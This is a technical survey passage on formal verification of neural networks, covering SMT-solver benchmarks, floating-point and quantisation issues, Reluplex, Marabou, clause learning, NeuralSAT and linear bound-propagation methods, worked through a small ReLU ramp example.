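Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how well unmodified SMT solvers handle smooth activations. They trained networks on 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor to predict two temperatures and the torque from nine other measurements. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two hidden layers (16 and 8 neurons, or 32 and 16). They trained each architecture with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations.

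Each of the 90 queries tested whether changing every input by at most ε could change some output by δ or more, with ε set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 and δ set to 0.1 or 1. Each solver had an hour per query.

| Solver | ReLU, solved of 30 | Sigmoid, solved of 30 | Tanh, solved of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices 2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

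All seven sigmoid answers were for δ = 1, which is a very loose requirement because the researchers had scaled the data to a range only 1 or 2 wide. On the largest sigmoid network it could handle, which had 32 neurons, MathSAT solved only one of the six queries. That query took 1,475 seconds, compared with 0.045 seconds on the ReLU network of the same shape.

The ReLU results look much better than those for ACAS Xu in 2017, but these networks were far smaller. On the hardest queries, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, MathSAT and cvc5 each needed about 48 minutes for the 64-neuron network, and no solver finished the network with layers of 32 and 16.

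### Rounding changes the function

The theories discussed so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network usually computes in 32-bit floating point, the default in the main machine-learning libraries. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that rounding breaks. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The denominator at the second point should be 16.00000286, but the format cannot represent that number and rounds it up to about 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small.

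The result also depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is 0, because rounding removes the 1, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) is 1. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a floating-point network can be verified only if the order of all its operations is known. ONNX, the file format in which verifiers receive networks, does not specify this order, and parallel hardware can make the results vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision model is therefore the wrong target for verification. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for formalising networks in the proof assistant Lean, separates the exact real numbers it uses for theorems from an explicit finite-precision model for execution.

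Manino and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the difference matters in practice. They took 208 properties for which real-number verifiers had found counterexamples, translated the networks into C and reran the counterexamples. For all but two properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They had no independent way to check the properties that the verifiers had declared safe, so the result does not show how often proofs carry over.

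A property proved with a wide margin can hold despite small rounding errors. The ramp's true maximum is 0.5, so the claim that y is at most 0.6 still holds if rounding never raises the output by more than 0.1. Lower precision can make the rounding error larger than that margin.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's weights and intermediate values as small integers, usually of 8 bits, to save computing time and memory. Suppose a device stores the ramp network in only 3 bits, which allow eight values from −4/3 to 1 in steps of 1/3. The bias −0.5 lies halfway between −1/3 and −2/3. If the device rounds such ties away from zero, the bias becomes −2/3, and at x = 1 the output is

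ReLU(1) − ReLU(1 − 2/3) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3,

which violates the claim. If the device rounds ties towards zero, the bias becomes −1/3, the output never exceeds 1/3, and the claim holds. The proof over the reals is the same in both cases, so it cannot tell the two devices apart.

Three bits is an extreme choice, but Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, cite earlier work that found similar discrepancies in networks used in practice. They define a quantised layer by three steps:

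1. Multiply the inputs by integer weights and add the bias: s = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b.
2. Divide by a power of two and round down: r = ⌊s/2ᵏ⌋.
3. Cut the result off at both ends: y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r)).

Rounding in a low-precision network turns the two straight lines of a ReLU into a staircase. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so splitting the function into linear pieces becomes extremely inefficient.

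The theory of bit-vectors describes these operations exactly. Its variables are fixed-length strings of bits, and its addition, multiplication and shifts work as they do in a processor. A solver can replace each operation with the logic gates that perform it, a step called bit-blasting. It can then give the resulting Boolean formula to a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false logic. A theory of fixed-point numbers would describe quantised networks more naturally, but in 2021 it had only prototype solvers.

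#### How hard are quantised networks to verify?

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying a quantised network against a bit-vector specification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger. The proof starts from Boolean formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists", such as

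for all p, there exists q such that p ≠ q.

It packs all the values of a variable into one bit-vector, with one bit for every combination of the "for all" variables. In this example p takes both values, so its vector is 01. The network's input supplies the vector for q, and 10 works because it differs from 01 in both positions. With k "for all" variables, each vector needs 2ᵏ bits, but the query stays short because it only has to include the width, and 2ᵏ has just k + 1 binary digits.

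The proof therefore relies on enormous numbers, whereas real devices typically use 4 to 8 bits. At a fixed small width, a counterexample is short and running the network once confirms it, so the problem is back in NP. Henzinger and colleagues present the theorem as part of the reason verifiers can handle only much smaller networks if the networks are quantised, but it does not explain why the 6-bit networks in their own experiments were hard to verify.

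#### A better bit-vector formula

Their practical contribution is a formula that solvers can handle more easily. It starts from guaranteed ranges for all the neurons and makes three changes to an earlier encoding:

- **Dead branches.** If a neuron's range shows that its value never falls below 0 or never reaches the upper cut-off, the formula leaves out that case.
- **Fewer bits.** The earlier encoding reserved 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits for a sum of n products of k-bit numbers, which is 23 bits for 784 inputs of 6 bits. If the range shows that the sum stays between −500 and 900, 11 bits are enough.
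- **Shared multiplications.** If the formula already contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting the bits of 3x one place to the left.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the local robustness of networks with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit values, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The possible inputs are finite but too many to enumerate. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. The table gives the share of queries solved with each encoding, using the solver Boolector with the SAT solver CaDiCaL for both.

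| Allowed change per pixel | MNIST, earlier | MNIST, new | Fashion-MNIST, earlier | Fashion-MNIST, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% | 51% | 87% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 8% | 81% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% | 2% | 63% |
| 4 | 1% | 56% | 0% | 41% |

The paper reports a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude, but that figure compares the new method with the earlier encoding running on a different SAT solver, Lingeling. When both encodings ran on CaDiCaL, the median time on MNIST fell by a factor of about 560 and the mean by about 44. These figures exclude time-outs, so each encoding's times cover a different set of queries, and the new encoding's set includes many that the earlier one could not finish.

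Almost all of the improvement came from using the ranges to remove dead branches. When Henzinger and colleagues enabled every optimisation, the solver answered 318 MNIST queries. It answered 316 without shared multiplications, 315 without reduced bit-widths, and only 88 without dead-branch removal. Range calculations also avoided many splits in the ACAS Xu experiments.

### Software verifiers on neural-network code

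SMT solvers also have a theory of floating-point arithmetic, but Henzinger and colleagues describe verification methods for it as extremely inefficient. An alternative is to translate the network into C, which fixes the order of operations, and run a software verifier on the program. Tools such as CBMC and ESBMC analyse C code at the level of individual bits, often using an SMT or SAT solver. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a first collection of test programs, showed that these tools struggled with larger networks and had incomplete support for the standard maths library, math.h.

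Manino and colleagues expanded the collection to 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They established most of the correct answers in advance, either by running the program on every possible 32-bit input or by building networks whose behaviour was known. Some of these networks encode Boolean formulas with clauses of any length, using an extended version of the construction in the NP-completeness proof. The 2024 versions of eight software verifiers each had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

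| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

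The average verifier solved 42% of the programs that contained a single small layer, but under 10% in every category of whole networks. For reinforcement-learning networks from the neural-network verification competition VNN-COMP, the rate was 3%, and CBMC produced all of those answers. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) also reports that ESBMC reached its limits on quantised graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. By contrast, Manino and colleagues say the best real-number verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some robustness properties.

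In a 32-bit program, exponentials are a problem because the value of exp(x) depends on how the library computes and rounds it. Decidability is not in doubt, as it is over the reals, because the program has finitely many inputs. When Manino and colleagues added the C code of one library, MUSL, to the 180 programs that call functions like exp, nearly all the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka on those programs disappeared. CPAchecker and PeSCo gave more answers with the added code, but most of them were wrong.

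Progress has been uneven. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, ran its competition versions from 2018 to 2026 on the full collection. The 2024 version gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect. They conclude that software verifiers need decision procedures designed for neural networks, and plan to adapt methods from the real-number verifiers to floating-point arithmetic.

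## How do SMT solvers built for networks work?

The first specialised solvers handled only ReLU networks over the real numbers, which can be translated exactly into linear arithmetic. They add rules that hold only for ReLUs to the usual SMT solver design, instead of changing the formula. In that design, one part searches through ReLU states and another checks linear constraints. The best known of these solvers is Reluplex, which was tested on networks about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

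### Reluplex

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends linear real arithmetic with the atom ReLU(v, a), which is true exactly when a = max(0, v). A network and a linear property can then be written as a conjunction, without an "or" for each ReLU.

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables. The backward-facing variable holds the ReLU's input and appears in the equations connecting it to the previous layer. The forward-facing variable holds the output and appears in the next layer's equations. In the ramp example, the first ReLU has input v = x and output a, the second has input w = x − 0.5 and output b, and y = a − b.

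Simplex lets variables go out of bounds temporarily while it looks for a solution. Reluplex also lets a ReLU pair break temporarily, so that a differs from max(0, v), and repairs it later. Five rules deal with ReLUs:

- **Update_b** changes the input to match the output. It requires a nonbasic input variable and an output that is not negative.
- **Update_f** changes the output to max(0, input). It requires a nonbasic output variable.
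- **PivotForRelu** swaps a basic variable of the pair with a nonbasic variable, so that one of the two updates becomes possible.
- **ReluSplit** creates two cases. One sets the input's lower bound to 0 (active), and the other sets its upper bound to 0 (inactive).
- **ReluSuccess** returns sat when every variable is within its bounds and no pair is broken.

To see how the repairs work, suppose the designer had falsely claimed that, for the ramp, y always stays below 0.4. The query is then y ≥ 0.4. The solver writes the equations as v = x, w = x − 0.5 and a = y + b, and starts with x, y and b at 0.

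| Step | x | v | a | w | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| pivot v with x | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| apply Update_b to the first pair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Raising y breaks the first pair, because a is now 0.4 while max(0, v) is still 0. After the last step, both pairs hold and every variable is within its bounds, so the solver returns sat, with x = 0.4 as the counterexample, without having had to fix either ReLU as active or inactive.

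Repairs can also undo one another. If the solver had applied Update_f to the first pair instead, a would have returned to 0, which could have pushed y back below 0.4. Reluplex therefore counts how often it has updated or pivoted each pair, and splits on a ReLU only when its count reaches five. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. Each split fixes the ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, and a network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting must end. With exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete.

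### Tighter bounds and longer jumps back

Reluplex also uses its equations to narrow the range of each variable. If a basic variable z equals a weighted sum of nonbasic variables xⱼ with coefficients cⱼ, then

z ≥ (sum of cⱼ · lower bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ · upper bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ < 0).

Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives an upper limit. These limits hold whatever values the variables currently have. A ReLU must be active if its input or output has a positive lower limit, and inactive if its input has a negative upper limit, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

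The original ramp query can be settled in this way. Reluplex works with non-strict bounds, so the query becomes y ≥ 0.6.

1. Since a = y + b, with y ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0, a is at least 0.6.
2. A positive output means that the first ReLU is active. Therefore a = x, and x is at least 0.6.
3. The second ReLU's input, x − 0.5, is then at least 0.1. That ReLU is also active, so b = x − 0.5.
4. Substituting both gives y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6.

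The solver returns unsat without splitting. A general solver also settles a query this small immediately, so the example shows how the method works, not that it is faster. In a larger network, fixing one ReLU can fix others in later layers.

Reluplex tightens bounds more often than general solvers do. It tightens them for one variable after every pivot and for all the equations once every few thousand pivots. As a result, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

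Contradictory bounds can also show that an earlier choice was wrong. Suppose the solver is eight splits deep when it finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound, and the contradiction already follows from the fifth split. The solver can then undo splits eight, seven and six at once instead of trying their alternatives. This is back-jumping, a basic form of the conflict analysis in SAT solvers. Katz and colleagues left more advanced forms to future work.

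### The ACAS Xu results of 2017

Reluplex answered all eight of the simple queries on which the general solvers mostly failed. Katz and colleagues then used it to test ten properties that matter for the aircraft system, some on dozens of networks and some on only one. The table gives total times for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer. "Depth" is the largest number of nested splits for each of those networks, averaged across them.

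| Property | Result | Hours | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Similar conditions: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 proved | 0.1 | 55 | 88,388 |
| | 35 violated | 22.9 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 7.8 | 22 | 52,080 |
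| 4. Another case with the intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 proved | 3.5 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6. Consistent advice in one input region | 1 proved | 50.1 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 violated | 11.1 | 69 | 116,697 |
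| 9. Consistent advice in one input region | 1 proved | 27.7 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10. Consistent advice in one input region | 1 proved | 5.5 | 49 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. Computing these answers took about ten days. Property 6 took more than two days for one network of 300 ReLUs.

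In most rows, the solver made two to four splits per second, so it did a large amount of simplex work for each split. The exception is the one network that satisfies Property 2, where it made 88,388 splits in under eight minutes, or about 190 per second. Either the split count or the time may be a misprint.

The 35 violations of Property 2 came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. The violation of Property 8, however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

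Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points on one network. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the box. For one point, it rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1, so a box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. A wider box usually leaves more ReLUs unstable. They could prove global robustness, which compares two copies of the network over all inputs, only for small networks.

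The tests timed the complete program, so they do not separate the contributions of the repairs, the tighter bounds and back-jumping.

### Planet

Planet, the customised solver that Ehlers built in 2017, starts from a linear relaxation of the whole network. If a ReLU's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a has to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ v and a ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

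The three lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. In the ramp example, x runs from −1 to 1, so the third condition for the first ReLU is a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The query requires a to be at least 0.6, so x must be at least 0.2. The first ReLU is therefore active, and a = x. The relaxation of the second ReLU includes b ≥ x − 0.5, so y = x − b is at most 0.5, which is a contradiction. Planet can thus refute the query without splitting and without determining the second ReLU's state.

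In larger networks, a SAT solver proposes states for some of the ReLUs, and a linear programming solver checks them against the relaxation of the others. Planet then works out which other states follow, much as a SAT solver propagates the consequences of a guess. If the constraints contradict one another, Planet searches for a small group of states that causes the conflict and learns a clause from it. This search takes repeated calls to the linear programming solver.

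### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine, and at first it supported only ReLU and max constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which handles more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint, including sigmoid and tanh, and no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default.

Marabou makes splits faster by adding a variable d = a − v for each ReLU, where a is the output, v is the input and d ≥ 0. The ReLU is active if d ≤ 0 and inactive if a ≤ 0, so each side of a split only changes a bound. Adding equations during the search would force the solver to recompute its table. Avoiding this cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half, according to Wu and colleagues. Marabou also no longer has to store a copy of the table at each split. A better data structure made one preparatory step,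 tightening bounds across all the constraints, about 60 times faster. Both figures measure components, so the gain on a complete query may be smaller.

DeepSoI has replaced the repair rules. It adds up how far each ReLU is from being satisfied at the current values and tries to reduce the total to zero. Since a is at least 0 and at least v, a ReLU's violation is the smaller of a and a − v. In the second row of the ramp table above, v is 0 and a is 0.4, so the first ReLU contributes 0.4. The smaller of two expressions isn't a linear function, so DeepSoI selects one expression for each ReLU, minimises the resulting linear sum, and then revises the selection partly at random. If the total doesn't reach zero, Marabou splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice.

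Marabou 2.0 also keeps a record of the network's layers, which general SMT solvers lack. At every new search state, it calculates ranges for the neurons layer by layer and passes them to the solver. If the user supplies only a list of constraints, Marabou tries to reconstruct the layers from them. Wu and colleagues used this feature to check whether users of Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles they examined and found counterexamples for some.

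### Conv-Reluplex

Convolutional layers are linear and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so a solver such as Marabou can include both in its constraints. *Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, instead applies the original Reluplex only to the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. It runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, stores the resulting features, and uses Reluplex to search a box around them for a feature vector that changes the classification. If Reluplex finds one, the method tries to find an image that produces it.

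An unsat answer from this method does not prove that the classifier is robust around the image, because a small change to the pixels can move the features outside the box that Reluplex checked. The box also contains feature vectors that no image produces, so a sat answer may be a false alarm. Xu and colleagues discard a counterexample if their equations for recovering an image have no solution.

A recovered image may not be a correct counterexample either. The rule for reversing max-pooling lowers any stored value above the target maximum but never raises one. If the stored values are 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the target is 4, the rule gives 1, 1, 4 and 4, as intended. If the target is 7, it changes nothing and the maximum stays at 6. The equations for the convolutional layer keep each pixel between 0 and 1, but they do not require the image to resemble the original. Each recovered image therefore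 has to go through the whole network before it counts as a counterexample, and its distance from the original needs a separate check.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on one MNIST classifier with just over 4,000 ReLUs and did not compare it with other verifiers. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that no feature vector within 0.2 of the stored features changed the class, and at 0.3 it found one that the network classified as a 5. They then retrained the network on some of the recovered images. Accuracy on other images recovered the same way rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%. Retraining also changed the features, so boxes of the same width before and after retraining correspond to different sets of images.

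### Learning from conflicts

Marabou 2.0 did not yet have full clause learning. The simplest clause a solver can learn from a conflict rules out its current combination of ReLU states. In a tree search, this saves no work within the same query, because the search never returns to that exact combination. A useful clause has to leave out the states that did not contribute to the conflict.

*DeepCDCL* (2024) adds clause learning to Marabou, with Z3 as the SAT solver. It looks for the neuron states responsible for a dead end by elastic filtering, which allows constraints to be violated with a penalty and solves the linear program repeatedly to find which ones must be violated. To save time, DeepCDCL runs this analysis in a separate thread and considers only the most recent dead end.

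*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) obtains the clause from the proof of the contradiction. When a set of linear constraints has no solution, simplex can supply a multiplier for each equation so that the weighted sum of the equations cannot hold within the variables' bounds. The solver then checks where each of those bounds came from.

Suppose that in the ramp example the solver has guessed that the second ReLU is active and then that the first is inactive. The guess about the first ReLU gives a ≤ 0, and b ≥ 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. Since y = a − b, these bounds imply y ≤ 0, which contradicts the query's requirement that y ≥ 0.6. The contradiction doesn't depend on the guess about the second ReLU, so the solver learns that the first ReLU must be active.

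In larger networks, many of the bounds come from earlier tightening steps. PICID traces these bounds back through the proofs of those steps until it reaches bounds that come from the query itself or from a guess. It also removes steps that the contradiction does not need, adapting a method that *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) used to make proofs smaller.

PICID uses CaDiCaL as its SAT solver and Marabou as its theory solver. Isac and colleagues compared PICID with the version of Marabou that records proofs. They allowed up to 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for the other two sets.

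| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | Marabou solved | PICID solved | PICID on 16 cores solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 127 | 137 | 155 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 128 | 1,080 | 786 | 866 | 895 |
| MNIST | 512–1,024 | 540 | 200 | 234 | 269 |
| Cersyve (controllers) | 64–198 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The gains on a single core came mainly from unsat queries. On MNIST, proofs rose from 165 to 209, while counterexamples fell from 35 to 25. PICID also wrongly answered unsat on one Cersyve query for which Marabou found a counterexample.

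Isac and colleagues report that, on unsat queries, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou slowed down by writing its proofs in a standard format. PICID was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as Marabou with its own proof format, based on average times for queries that all versions solved. PICID also has a new rule for choosing which ReLU to split on, so clause learning may account for only part of the improvement.

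In recent preliminary tests that add to the 2017 comparison with general solvers, cvc5 solved none of the ACAS Xu queries when given two hours for each.

#### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Even a clause that lists every guess that led to a dead end can help when the user runs several related queries on the same network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues keep Marabou's conflicts and reuse them in later queries in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). A conflict remains valid if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the old one also allowed. For example, if no input in a large box can produce a certain combination of ReLU states and violate the property, no input in a smaller box inside it can either.

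Reusing conflicts can speed up the search for the largest box in which a classification stays the same. The program tries one radius, then a smaller one if it finds a counterexample or a larger one if it proves robustness. Conflicts carry over only from larger boxes to smaller ones, so the program can reuse those from attempts that found a counterexample, but not those from completed proofs. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on MNIST images. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images whose radius was determined within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

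The gain was larger for a spacecraft docking controller. If a query timed out, the program split the input region in half and gave each half the conflicts it had already learned. This reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a factor of 1.92. The comparison covers the 491 queries that needed such a split and excludes 189 easier ones. On average, the solver drew fewer than two conclusions per task from inherited conflicts, so a single conclusion near the top of the search tree probably removed a large part of the tree.

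In a third test, the program looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine how a traffic-sign classifier labels an image. Reuse helped the program reach small sets sooner but barely changed their final size, which averaged 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, keeps the DPLL(T) loop and clause learning but relies on network abstraction as its theory solver. Where Reluplex searches for exact values that satisfy the equations, NeuralSAT calculates ranges that are guaranteed to contain every value the neurons can take. It works as follows:

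1. It creates a Boolean variable for each ReLU, which is true if the ReLU is active.
2. The Boolean engine works out any states that its clauses force, and otherwise guesses a state for one ReLU.
3. The theory solver calculates ranges for the neurons and outputs under the states chosen so far.
4. If the output range rules out a violation of the property, the current case is impossible. The solver traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it, learns a clause and backtracks.
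5. If a violation is still possible, the new ranges may show that more ReLUs have a fixed state. The theory solver reports these to the Boolean engine, and the loop continues until it finds a counterexample or has excluded every case.

In the ramp example, NeuralSAT might first guess that ReLU(x) is inactive. The output then cannot be positive, so NeuralSAT learns that ReLU(x) must be active. The relaxation of the second ReLU rules out that case too, as it does in Planet, so the query is unsat after one guess.

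The ranges can include outputs that the network never produces, so a range that reaches 0.6 does not prove that the property fails, and NeuralSAT has to keep splitting. But the ranges often let it dismiss a case without running simplex on the full set of equations.

That exchange worked well on ACAS Xu. In Isac and colleagues' tests, which used only CPUs, NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries, while PICID solved 155 with 16 cores. NeuralSAT's unsat answers took 76 seconds on average, compared with 618 for PICID, even though PICID's average excludes the 25 proofs it did not finish. Both programs learn clauses, so clause learning alone cannot explain the difference. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to its abstraction methods. NeuralSAT also came fourth in the 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP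 2026)*).

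## How can a verifier bound a network's output without splitting into cases?

NeuralSAT dismisses a case when the range it calculates for the output contains no violation. If the range for the whole input region contains no violation, the property holds and the verifier doesn't need to split. A method that only calculates such ranges is sound but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" whenever its range is too wide to exclude a violation. The calculation is fast, so the leading verifiers try it first and repeat it throughout any later search.

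The methods differ mainly in how they enclose an unstable ReLU. In the table, the ReLU has input z and output a, where z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and λ = u/(u − l). The last column gives the upper bound each method proves for the ramp example. The true maximum is 0.5, and the designer claims it is at most 0.6.

| Method | Constraints on an unstable ReLU | Ramp: y is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ a ≤ u | 1 |
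| Linear bounds, slope α fixed in advance | αz ≤ a ≤ λ(z − l) | 1 (with α = 0) |
| Zonotopes | λz ≤ a ≤ λ(z − l) | 0.875 |
| Linear bounds, slope α tuned | αz ≤ a ≤ λ(z − l) | 0.75 |
| Triangles with linear programming, star sets | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ λ(z − l) | 0.75 |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | one set that encloses both ReLUs | 0.5 |

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It bounds each weighted sum as Reluplex does, by taking each input at its lower or upper bound depending on the sign of its weight. A ReLU then turns its input range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

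In the ramp example, x runs from −1 to 1, so a = ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and b = ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The output y = a − b therefore lies between −0.5 and 1. An output of 1 would require a = 1 and b = 0 for the same input, but a is 1 only at x = 1, where b is 0.5. The intervals allow this impossible combination because they do not record that a and b depend on the same x, and every layer of a deep network adds more such combinations.

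### Triangles and linear programming

Planet's triangle, whose three sides appear in the table, is more precise than an interval. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, where convex means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear programming solver can search for the largest output that satisfies all the triangles at once.

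For the ramp, the upper side of the triangle for a is a ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the lower sides for b are b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Subtracting each lower side from the upper one gives two limits:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − x/2.

The first limit rises with x and the second falls. They meet at x = 0.5, where both equal 0.75, so the linear programme proves only that y is at most 0.75. At that point it allows a = 0.75, although ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. It therefore cannot prove the true claim that y is at most 0.6.

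Planet could refute the same query without splitting because it also used the query's requirement that y be at least 0.6, whereas the bounds here use only the range of the input.

### Backward linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods published in 2018 and 2019, avoid the linear programming solver by enclosing each ReLU between just two lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is a = αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1, because no single line can follow both lower sides of the triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how such lines give a bound on the output:

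1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. To find an upper bound, replace each ReLU output with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. The result is linear in the ReLUs' inputs, and these are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute those sums and return to step 2, until only the network's inputs remain.
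4. The output is now at most Ax + d, for some row of coefficients A and constant d. If each input can differ from x₀ by at most δ, the largest possible value is Ax₀ + δ‖A‖₁ + d, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The verifier computes a lower bound the same way, with the lines exchanged. To draw the lines, it first needs a range for every ReLU's input. It finds each range by treating that input as the output of a smaller network and running the same procedure, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers.

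For the ramp, a has a positive weight and b a negative one, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

Since x lies between −1 and 1, y is at most |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α.

CROWN uses the neuron's input range to choose an α that keeps the lower line close to the ReLU. The input of ReLU(x − 0.5) runs from −1.5 to 0.5 and is mostly negative, so the flat line (α = 0) fits best. It gives a bound of 1, which is no better than the interval bound, while α = 1 would give 1.5. The line that fits the ReLU most closely does not always give the best bound on the output.

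### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN chooses the slopes according to their effect on the final bound. It starts from some initial slopes, calculates how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, and adjusts them all in the direction that tightens the bound. This is gradient ascent, the procedure used to train networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and only the slopes change.

For the ramp, the bound is 1 − α/2 while α is at most 0.5, and 1.5α beyond that. As α increases from 0 in steps of 0.25, the bound falls from 1 to 0.875 and then 0.75, but rises to 1.125 at the next step, so the best slope is 0.5. At that slope the coefficient of x is zero, and the bound of 0.75 matches that of the full linear programme without using a solver.

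Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is correct whenever the search stops. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around this method, tunes the hidden neurons' ranges and the output bound together.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in these bounds. Functional loss comes from a poor choice of lines, and geometric loss comes from requiring the lines to hold over too large a set. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss, because the best slopes make its linear bound on a layer as tight as possible over the box formed by the ranges it uses. The gap of 0.25 that remains with the best slope is therefore geometric loss.

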